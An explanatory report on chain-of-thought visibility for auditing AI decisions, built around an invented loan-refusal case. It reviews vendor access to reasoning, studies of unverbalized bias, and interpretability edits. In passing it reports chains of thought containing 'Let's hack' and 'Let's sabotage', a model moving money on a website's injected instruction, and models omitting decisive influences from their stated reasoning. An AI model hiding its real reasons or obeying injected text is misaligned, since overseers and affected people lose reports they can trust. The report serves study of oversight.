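# What happens when AI models' reasoning is made visible to auditors, institutions and the public

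## What can be made visible, and to whom

A large language model writes its output one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers, and this preliminary text is called its chain of thought. It often reads like a person working through a problem on paper. The model's internals are its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes from those weights for each input. Outsiders can in principle examine either the chain of thought or the internals, and the two give very different views of how the model reached a decision.

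A bank screens loan applications with a reasoning model rented from an AI company. (This example, including its figures, is invented.) The bank sends the model each application as text and receives a recommendation with a one-sentence explanation. One applicant, a self-employed electrician who has lived at three addresses in four years, is refused, and the reason given is irregular income. She suspects that her surname, which is common among recent immigrants, counted against her. How much anyone can learn about whether it did depends on what they are allowed to see.

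### Five views of one refusal

The simplest check is to submit an application again with only the surname changed and compare the two recommendations. This requires only black-box access, which is permission to send inputs and read outputs. A single swap proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester repeats the swap many times over many applications. If r(x, a) is the share of runs in which the model refuses application x with surname a, the effect of the surname is the average of r(x, a) − r(x, b) over all the applications. If the model refuses 43% of the time with one set of surnames and 38% with the other, the surname accounts for the five-point difference, since the tester changed nothing else. The average can hide differences between applications, however. The surname might affect only borderline applications, and the electrician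 could learn whether hers was one of them only from repeated runs of her own application. Swap tests also detect only the influences that testers think to vary.

The raw, unedited chain of thought can reveal things that nobody thought to vary. It might contain a remark about the surname, an arithmetic error, or a misreading of a tax refund on a bank statement as a debt. But the absence of the surname does not rule out the electrician's suspicion, for reasons explained below.

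A reasoning summary is a shortened or cleaned version of the model's reasoning text, which the AI company shows in place of the original. It is easier to read, but a summariser could drop a passing remark about a surname as minor, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

Software can also compute an explanation without relying on what the model writes. One common method divides a score among the input factors. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60 and the electrician scores 0.41. The method might split the gap of −0.19 into −0.12 for irregular income, −0.09 for the short time at her address and +0.02 for low debt. One way to compute the split is to add the factors to the calculation in every possible order and average the change each one makes. This works better for a scoring formula with a fixed list of inputs than for a language model that reads free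 text, where evidence about income may appear in a dozen places. The split also doesn't show why a factor matters. The −0.09 for her address history could reflect that frequent moves predict missed payments, or merely that they go along with being a recent immigrant.

White-box access, finally, is permission to examine or alter the internals. An auditor (a person or body other than the developer's own team that examines a system and reports on it) could look for a pattern of activations that accompanies immigrant surnames, suppress it, and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. This is the closest an auditor can get to the computation itself, but the internals are an enormous quantity of unlabeled numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, says that building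 dependable oversight tools from the study of internals would take further research breakthroughs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly reported in its own *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that methods for reading internals do not yet give as much insight as the written reasoning.

### Why the reasoning is there to read

The chain of thought is the most readable part of a language model's reasoning, and it is informative because of how these models compute. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the Transformer, which passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. The number of layers limits how many steps, each building on the last, the model can complete before it produces the next token. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack in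 the next round of computation. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text, and the model needs its chain of thought as working memory, much as most people need paper for long multiplication.

Korbak and colleagues build on this to define the externalized reasoning property, which has two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture. The second is an observation about current models, which learned from vast amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way. In theory, a model could use English words as a private code, and the architectural argument does not rule that out.

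Training also affects what a chain of thought reveals. When developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, they reward the final answer and, in the plain version of the method, put no direct pressure on the text that led to it. The chain of thought can then contain material that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Researchers have found lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in chains of thought, and in one case a model gave a website's instruction as its reason for transferring money.

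So the text is evidence about the computation but not a copy of it, because the computation happens in the activations and only some of it has to pass through words. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model to write down what matters. The first is necessity, when the task is too hard to do without writing. The second is propensity, when the model could manage without writing but tends to write out its reasoning anyway. Propensity is a much weaker reason. They warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, reading the text can catch some misbehaviour but gives no strong evidence of safety, since the text can look harmless while the harmful part happens in the activations.

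The paper concerns sabotage and escape from human control, not consumer lending, but its distinction is discouraging for the bank. Assessing a short loan application probably takes no long chain of dependent steps, and a surname can slightly influence the decision without any. The model therefore writes its reasoning about the electrician mostly out of propensity rather than necessity, and experiments have already found chains of thought that leave out influences on the answer.

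The chain of thought may not stay readable, either. Heavier reinforcement learning could push the text away from legible English. Some experimental architectures carry out long reasoning in numbers and would need no text. A developer might also train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more polite, which could weaken its connection to what drives the answer.

That last possibility has led to an argument against showing the text to users. If everyone can read it, the developer comes under pressure to make it look safe and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and training the model to produce safe-looking text may ruin the text as evidence. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way on visibility to users. The Frontier Model Forum goes somewhat further and declines to recommend public disclosure, because it thinks developers should not be under pressure to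 sanitise the text. Its members also have commercial reasons to keep raw reasoning private. The argument is still serious, but it applies much more to publication than to confidential reading by an auditor, which carries less risk of public embarrassment and so gives the developer less reason to sanitise the text.

### Faithful explanations, bias and discrimination

An explanation, whether the model wrote it or a separate method computed it, is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. A true and plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. The electrician's income really is irregular, and that is a sensible reason to hesitate over a loan. But if a tester changes her income to a steady salary and the model still refuses, then changes her surname and the model no longer refuses, the stated reason was unfaithful, because the refusal depended on her surname rather than her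 income.

Testers can check whether a model relies on its chain of thought by altering the text partway and letting the model continue to an answer. If the answer hardly ever changes, the model probably relied little on the text. Korbak and colleagues list this among the measures that researchers should develop. They complain that existing tests of faithfulness mostly use simple question answering and do not distinguish between a model needing to reason in writing and merely tending to do so.

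Outsiders are badly placed to check whether a reasoning summary matches the raw chain of thought, or whether the chain of thought matches the model's computation. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a commentary by Asimov's Addendum from when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model, pointed out that third parties had few tools for the first comparison and fewer still for the second.

Bias here means a systematic shift in decisions that an attribute of the input causes. The five-point gap between surnames is a bias, and so is a tendency to refuse people with heavy debts, which the bank wants in a screening system. Calling a bias discrimination involves a further judgement that the shift is unfair or unlawful. A test can establish the bias, but whether it is discrimination depends on which attribute causes the shift, what justification the lender can offer and which country's law applies. Discrimination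 is also possible when the model ignores surnames. If it penalises frequent moves, it may still turn away immigrants at a higher rate, and a court might or might not accept the lender's reasons for the rule.

A bias is unverbalized when it exists but the chain of thought does not cite the attribute behind it as a reason. The electrician should worry about this case most, since reading the chain of thought alone would miss it.

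### Who sees what today

The large American companies now generally give a customer such as the bank a summary on request and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, but not the raw text.

Anthropic is the most explicit about this. According to *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the default is to return an empty field, and the main benefit Anthropic gives is that the answer starts sooner. Requests for the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic was once more open. Asimov's Addendum recorded it as showing the full chain of thought, and *Extended thinking*, an older Anthropic page, documents the switch to summaries with the Claude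 4 models, which the company said was to prevent misuse.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in an edition written for GPT-5.5 (the GPT-6 models have since followed), describes much the same arrangement. Customers do not get the raw reasoning. They must opt in to summaries, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. They can see how long the hidden reasoning was. In one sample response, it accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens the customer pays for. In another sample, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in one short sentence. The summary of its reasoning is a chatty first-person paragraph about perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm, which reads like a transcript of the model's thought but is not one.

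Google provides only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, and customers have to switch them on, according to documentation that covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated in November 2026, describes summaries and an encrypted version of the full reasoning for Grok 4.7. The setup in Meta's instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 also requests a summary and encrypted reasoning.

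In the Chinese developer DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which is on by default, the chain of thought is returned in its own field beside the answer. DeepSeek does not say there whether it edits the text first. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whoever runs the model can see every token it writes and examine its internals. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for implementers of its open-weight model, explains where the raw text appears and advises against showing it to end users. It adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this feature for now.

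The bank and other parties have an interest in the refusal. What each can ordinarily see depends on whether the bank rents a closed model or runs an open-weight one.

| Who | Closed model, rented | Open-weight model, run by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Internals; raw reasoning for as long as it keeps it | Internals, but not the bank's use of the model |
| Bank | Answers, summaries if it asks for them, encrypted reasoning | Raw reasoning and internals |
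| Outside auditor | Whatever the company or the bank agrees to | Internals of the published model; the bank's files by agreement |
| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers reach | Whatever its legal powers reach |
| Applicant | The decision and the reasons the bank gives her | The same |
| Public | The company's own reports, and black-box tests of the model | The model itself, but not the bank's instructions or files |

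Auditors get very different levels of access depending on their agreements with AI companies. Embedded evaluators get the most, working inside a company with access to some of its staff, systems and records. Other auditors get only the same black-box access as any paying customer.

Open weights expose the model but not how it is used. A researcher can download the bank's model without learning what instructions the bank gave it, and the fault may lie in those instructions. With the encrypted copy, the bank can store a full record of the reasoning behind the electrician's refusal but cannot read it. The developer can decrypt the record, but may not be willing to do so for a rejected borrower or her lawyer.

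### From seeing a flaw to ending it

Even if somebody gets the right view and finds that the surname counted, the electrician still has no loan. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticised treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. The paper traced some of the roots of that ideal of transparency, set out ten limitations on applying it to algorithms, and sketched a different way of classifying accountability that starts from those limitations. Written chains of thought from reasoning models came years later, but the same point applies to them, because seeing a system does not by itself make anybody answerable for what it does.

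There are at least five steps between seeing a flaw and eliminating it. The order of the steps is this report's own, not Ananny and Crawford's, and no law prescribes it.

1. **An accurate record exists.** If the bank left its Claude model on the default setting, it has no readable reasoning for the refusal. If it did save the reasoning and the text omits the surname, the record is complete and still misleading. Results from a swap test can serve as the record instead, provided that someone kept the applications and can still run the same version of the model.
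2. **Someone competent reads it.** A loan officer who skims hundreds of summaries a day is unlikely to notice a five-point gap, which shows only in the aggregate. A statistician might, if the bank employs one and assigns the work.
3. **The reader may tell others.** An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can know all about the surname effect and be unable to warn the regulator, let alone the applicants.
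4. **Someone has the power to order a change.** The bank can rewrite its instructions or stop using the model, but only the AI company can retrain a closed one. A regulator may be able to compel either of them. The electrician needs something more specific, which is for the bank to reopen her application. All of these are remedies, a remedy being whatever people do about a known flaw: correction, withdrawal, reopened decisions, compensation or a penalty.
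5. **Someone checks the change.** Say the bank adds an instruction to ignore surnames. The model may stop mentioning them in its chain of thought and go on refusing 43% of one group and 38% of the other. Anyone who reads the text will think the problem solved, and it takes another round of swap tests to find out that it is not.

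## Tests of whether written reasoning reveals hidden bias

Researchers have had evidence since 2023 that a language model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples, whose options they had reordered so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on the new question even when the answer there was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the written explanations never mentioned the ordering. Each one argued for whichever option the model had picked.

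Turpin's team knew what to look for because they had planted that influence, but a bank needs to find influences that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for these and ran it on seven models deciding whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

### How the search works

The search needs only black-box access and combines the swap test with a reading of the model's text. An attribute counts as an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped.

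For the loan task, the researchers made 2,500 synthetic applications from a public dataset and told each model to act as a loan officer. Software grouped the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these thirty and, without seeing the tested models' answers, proposed 256 attributes that might sway a biased or dishonest human officer. The attributes, some of them duplicates, included gender, religion, tone and grammar.

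GPT-4.1-mini then wrote two versions of each application for each attribute, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. This step is the most likely to spoil the test, because a rewrite can change more than the intended attribute. Shortening a résumé, for example, also removes achievements, which gives a model a sensible reason to prefer the longer version. GPT-5.2 therefore rated a sample of the pairs for every attribute, and the researchers dropped any attribute for which fewer than 75% of the pairs changed only the intended attribute. This removed 42% of the attributes across the three tasks. One was an age attribute in hiring, dropped because the rewritten résumés had changed the applicants' experience along with their apparent age. The results therefore don't show that the models ignore age.

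The loan task had 152 attributes left. Software then discarded those that a model already cited as a reason in more than 30% of its decisions on the unaltered applications, since nothing about them is hidden. This left 84 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model then decided both versions of 200 applications for each remaining attribute, and the sample doubled at each later stage. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning behind every decision that changed between versions to check whether it cited the attribute. Dismissing the applicant's religion as irrelevant counted as citing it, but repeating it while summarising the file did not.

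The researchers used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, to check whether the flips were more than chance. The test ignores pairs that got the same decision twice. If the attribute made no difference, the remaining pairs would be equally likely to flip in either direction. With b flips one way and c the other, the test computes (b − c)²/(b + c), and a large value would be unlikely if the attribute made no difference.

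At the usual 5% threshold, testing 84 attributes that had no effect would still produce about four false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, the corrected threshold was 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. Because they also checked the results after each stage, they set stricter thresholds for the early checks. After a quarter of the applications, a difference had to be twice as large, measured in standard errors, as at the end. They stopped testing an attribute once it reached significance or had less than a 1% chance of doing so, which reduced the computation by about a third.

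### One sentence about religion

Of the 84 attributes tested in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 59 were excluded because the model's reasoning cited them too often in flipped decisions, and 22 because their effect was not statistically significant. The remaining three all concerned ethnicity, race or religion.

The religion test added one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation and did not change the applicant's finances. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often than the majority-religion version. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions. In the pair that Arcuschin and colleagues print, neither response cites religion. One treats the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and the other treats it as outweighed by his creditworthiness.

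To illustrate the test with invented counts, suppose that 225 applications were approved only in the minority-religion version, 132 were approved only in the majority-religion version, and the other 2,143 got the same decision in both. The difference is 93 out of 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (225 − 132)²/357 ≈ 24.2. If changed decisions were equally likely to favor either version, a value at least that large would occur less than once in a million trials. The researchers reported a p-value of about nine in ten million for the religion effect, far below the corrected threshold.

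Some pairs also flipped by chance, because each version got only one response. Chance accounts for most or all of the 132 flips against the trend, and probably for a similar number in the other direction, so the sentence on religion may have decided as few as 93 cases. This makes the 12.4% harder to interpret. It corresponds to about 44 of the 357 flips, but the model omitted nothing by leaving out religion in cases where religion played no part. The model acknowledged the influence in nearly half of the 93 cases if all 44 mentions fell among them, but in only about one in eight if the mentions were spread evenly across all the flips. Either is consistent with the published rate, although there is much less doubt about other effects.

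Changing the applicant's stated ethnicity moved Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 6.0 points in favour of minority applicants, but the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, a janitor named Andre Thompson reports an income of $156,564. The reasoning calls this income implausible for a janitor and raises possible fraud when the application describes him as Caucasian, but calls it a strong income when the application describes him as African American. Each explanation would look like competent underwriting to someone who read only that one.

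### What the search found, and how far to trust it

Across the three tasks, the search flagged 52 unverbalized biases, with an average size of 3.4 points. In hiring, gender and Black-sounding names each affected five of the seven models, and the shifts favoured women and Black candidates. The loan and admissions results leaned the same way. Of the 52 biases, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or the minority group. Some of these 46 overlap, because the search counts a changed pronoun and a changed first name as different attributes.

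Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they say they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task used a single software engineering job description, so it cannot show whether the models would also favour women for a nursing post. The other six detections were about language. QwQ-32B preferred applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that did not ask for it, and some models approved more loans when the application was written in flawless English or a formal tone.

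All 52 findings passed the corrected McNemar test, but 17 of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from how the researchers computed the intervals. They used the Agresti–Caffo formula, which treats the two versions of each application as if they came from separate groups of applicants. Because the formula ignores this pairing, the intervals are too wide. For the religion effect, it gives a range of 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation on the invented counts above gives roughly 2.2 to 5.2. The intervals are therefore weak grounds for rejecting the 17 findings.

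The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable. The researchers call their effects lower bounds because strict thresholds suppress borderline detections. This supports treating the number of biases found as a lower bound, but not their sizes, since an effect is more likely to clear a strict threshold when chance has inflated it. When the researchers regenerated the rewritten résumés three times for Gemma 3 12B, the advantage for women was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The direction stayed the same, as it did for all nine attributes in that check.

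The researchers also tested the search on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide or disclose the bias. The search caught 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 disclosed ones. It missed six because GPT-5-mini mistook related words for an admission. On 100 samples that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini agreed with them 84% of the time. It tended to err by seeing citations that were not there, which makes the search more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report a false one.

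Written reasoning revealed large influences much more often. In one hiring test, living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points, and the model mentioned location in every flipped decision. Good English moved hiring decisions by 21.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it in 79% of responses. In Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the same attribute moved decisions by 3.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it in 1.0% of flips. Someone who reads only the reasoning would probably find the large influences but miss the small ones. Even for large influences, the 30% cut-off is lenient, because a bias still counts as verbalized if the reasoning omits it in two out of three flipped decisions.

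Models also differ widely in what they write down. For one race attribute in admissions, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, GPT-4.1 in 6.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.0%. In its reasoning, Grok guessed applicants' race from their names and counted it as a plus for diversity. In loan decisions, it noted the same kind of detail but called it irrelevant. The search excludes both cases as verbalized, so it would miss bias in a model that calls an attribute irrelevant but is still swayed by it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is too quick to label attributes as verbalized for Grok.

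Training a model to reason at length did not obviously make it disclose more of its biases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary one, were built from the same base model. On the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases. The filter, which removes attributes that a model cites in its reasoning, removed 97.0% of the significant attributes for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the ordinary one. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one task. These rates also do not measure the hidden reasoning in current systems. All seven models in the main study date from 2025, and several, including GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models, are not reasoning models and wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to.

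### Biased reasoning and biased answers

The search looks for biased decisions whose reasoning appears unbiased. Objectionable reasoning followed by a fair answer would also mislead an auditor, because she would pursue problems that affect nobody. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how closely biased reasoning and biased answers are correlated.

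The BBQ benchmark has 58,492 questions built around stereotypes. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something discreditable, but gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. Other versions supply the missing facts. Five small open models, with roughly two to eight billion weights each, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. Llama 3 70B then labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or not.

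Bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer were positively correlated for most of the eleven types of bias, but every correlation was below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, the correlations ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. A correlation of 0.56 means one measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other, so the reasoning provides some evidence of bias in the answer but is not a reliable guide to it.

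The true link could be stronger than that. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, although a model can misread a question without stereotyping anyone. They also used another model to label the reasoning, and it may have mislabelled some of it. Both kinds of error tend to pull a correlation towards zero. The researchers conclude that models differ from humans in this respect, but they tested no humans.

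In another experiment, they gave a model unbiased reasoning that it had written itself, and its answers generally became fairer, while biased reasoning made them worse. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer even when it is a poor record of the other influences on that answer. Much of the debate over faithfulness is about whether such reasoning should be called unfaithful.

### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

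Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for written reasoning. Replacing a step with its opposite must change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, which rules out a justification made up afterwards. The text must also disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Reasoning that omits a decisive attribute fails this standard because it is incomplete, even if the rest is sensible.

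Barez and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from experiments like Turpin's. In one by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), the prompt contained a hint at the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues worry because people already rely on chain-of-thought text. Of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, they classed 21.7% as having a method or safety argument that depends on the text being a faithful account of the model's reasoning. They classed 14 of the 35 medical papers the same way.

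An earlier version of their paper drew a reply, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, who object to treating a missing hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A Transformer combines many influences at once, and any account in ordinary sentences has to compress them. An account that leaves one out may still be accurate about the others. (Iván Arcuschin is an author of both the bias search and the paper they were answering, so the two bodies of work share some assumptions.)

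Zaman and Srivastava gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an entry in the metadata, or black squares marking the answer. When a model followed the hint, its chain of thought failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful texts, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one of them, which means the model had been using the text in those cases.

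Applied to the loan case, the dots test would show whether Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about debt and creditworthiness affected its decision. But a model could pass the test and still favour one religion in everything it wrote about debt.

Another of their measures, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. If c out of n sampled responses mention it, the score for a question is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small model's score rose to nearly 0.9 at sixteen attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, more attempts barely raised the small models' scores. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor's opinion as a sign that the model took the opinion into account all along and often left it out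 for brevity.

The loan case shows how lenient this measure is. If every response had an independent 12.4% chance of mentioning religion, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen attempts would be 1 − 0.876¹⁶, or 88%. A model that omits religion seven times out of eight would therefore score close to the best in the study, even though the bank runs its model only once and files one text. The calculation is encouraging for auditors, though, because running the model sixteen times on the same application is an easy way to find attributes worth testing.

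The faithful@k score also depends on a judge model to spot mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False mentions accumulate over sixteen attempts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test, and a test in which they made the model unlearn single steps, on texts with no trace of the hint's wording. Their findings held, but this check does not make faithful@k reliable.

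Their most informative method is causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. In the loan case, suppose the probability of approval is 0.50 for the majority-religion application with the reasoning the model wrote for it (all the numbers here are invented). Changing only the sentence on religion, while keeping that reasoning, raises the probability to 0.51, a direct effect of 0.01. Keeping the original application but inserting the reasoning the model wrote for the minority-religion version raises the probability to 0.90, an indirect effect of 0.40. Religion would then be affecting the decision almost entirely through the gentler description of the applicant's debts in the minority-religion reasoning.

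In the tests using the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This counts against the idea that such reasoning is always made up afterwards. It doesn't help the applicant much, because reasoning that doesn't name the bias won't reveal it to a reader, whether it carried the bias into the decision or was written afterwards. The method also requires the auditor to insert reasoning of her choice and read off probabilities, which a customer who gets only summaries and encrypted text cannot do.

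The standard that Barez and colleagues set is also hard to apply to the loan case. They class reasoning that hides a prompt's bias as actively misleading, and reasoning that leaves out an internal shortcut as lossy but not false. The published results for Claude Sonnet 4 show that religion shifted approvals and that the written reasoning seldom acknowledged it. They do not settle which category applies, because the search did not test whether the remarks about debt also affected the decisions. Completeness is hard to judge as well, because it describes the reasoning for a single decision, while the 3.7-point effect was measured across 2,500. In the invented counts, 2,143 applications got the same decision either way, and the reasoning for most of them could leave out religion without misleading anyone.

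In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous. This seems right for someone checking a lender, who needs to know whether religion or a surname affected the decision. Written reasoning that is accurate but leaves this out fails her as badly as false reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava do not really dispute that, since they accept the hint test as a useful measure of what a model reports and deny only that it measures faithfulness. Their distinction matters more for deciding what to try next. Taking more samples might reveal a factor that the model omits for brevity, but will do little to reveal one that it never writes down.

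### What an auditor may conclude

Suppose an auditor of the bank's model finds the electrician's surname in its reasoning. If the text gives the surname as a reason for refusal, she has a serious lead and a record the bank will struggle to explain, but she still doesn't know whether the surname changed the outcome or how often surnames change outcomes for other applicants. If the text mentions the surname and calls it irrelevant, she should not take that as assurance that it had no effect. Either way, her next step is a swap test on surnames, which she knows to run because the reasoning mentioned one.

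If the reasoning never mentions surnames, an auditor has learned very little about whether they affect the model's decisions. She can say that the model does not openly rely on surnames, but even after reading thousands of files she cannot say that it ignores them, because the biases in the loan study were of this kind and size.

A swap test that finds no effect supports a stronger conclusion, but it can miss small effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest effects that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time if the decision flips in a fifth of the pairs. An auditor who tests only surnames, at the usual 5% threshold, can detect a shift of 6.3 points with 400 applications and 4.4 points with 800, so she would need more than 400 to reliably detect the bank's five-point gap. If she tests dozens of attributes and lowers the threshold to 0.001 to compensate, she can detect only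 shifts of 6.5 points or more with 800 applications, and would need closer to 1,600 to detect the gap.

If the written reasoning doesn't mention the swapped detail but the swap test finds a shift, the auditor can report an unverbalized bias, but she cannot yet call it discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues say the same of their own results, which they offer as candidates for further audit. The auditor also cannot tell the electrician that she lost the loan because of her surname. Only repeated runs of the electrician's own application could show that.

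## Tests of what access to a model's internals adds

The auditor in the loan case can get a swap-test result without looking inside the model. Researchers have tested what white-box access would add to finding and repairing flaws. Edits to a model's internals removed a hiring bias that written instructions had not. The evidence that white-box access helps find flaws nobody has named yet is weaker, and in a large 2026 comparison clever prompting did better than white-box methods.

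Before most of these tests were run, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for giving auditors access to a model's internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had only black-box access. They argued that a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which to try and misses failures that nobody thought to look for. A system might also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning stayed biased, and a developer who knew the tests could adjust the model's answers on just those cases. Auditors with access to the internals could search for failures more efficiently, trace a fault to its mechanism, and retrain a copy of the model to bring out dormant abilities.

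Casper and colleagues also described kinds of access other than black-box and white-box. An auditor with grey-box access sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any procedure on the model without being able to copy the weights, which addresses much of a company's worry about theft. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results.

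In one sense their conclusion is hard to dispute, because an auditor who has the weights can still run every black-box test. But they argued from a review of techniques and did not give auditors different levels of access to the same model to see who found more.

### A hiring bias that instructions did not remove

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another ruled out both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups. These instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where four open-weight models showed gaps of about two percentage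 points or less.

The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's text and the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points, and some individual combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large even after the researchers deleted the passage about diversity from Meta's text.

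When the commercial models had to give their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test because the newer model rejected nearly everybody. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning, so the bias was unverbalized. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately with a looser limit, reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the name and pronouns, and its reasoning never cited either. It recommended "Tamika Williams" for her twenty years of progressively responsible experience and turned down "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for its dated format.

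Karvonen and Marks found all of this with black-box access, but they needed access to the models' internals for the repair. They could therefore attempt it only on the four open-weight models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B. They could test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Claude models but not edit them, so the study provides no evidence on whether the repair would work on those models.

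### What the edit does

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way to move through that space. To find a direction for race, the researchers averaged the activations over texts about White people, did the same for matching texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other.

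As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and that they average (5, 4) for texts with typically White names and (1, 1) for texts with typically Black names. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so a step of length one in that direction is u = (0.8, 0.6). An activation's position along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The average for White names is at 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4 and the average for Black names is at 1.4, so their midpoint, b, is 3.9.

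Now the model reads one résumé under two names, which produce the activations (6, 2) and (2, −1). These lie at 6.0 and 1.0 along the direction, and the edit moves both to 3.9:

- (6, 2) − 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.32, 0.74)
- (2, −1) + 2.9 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.32, 0.74)

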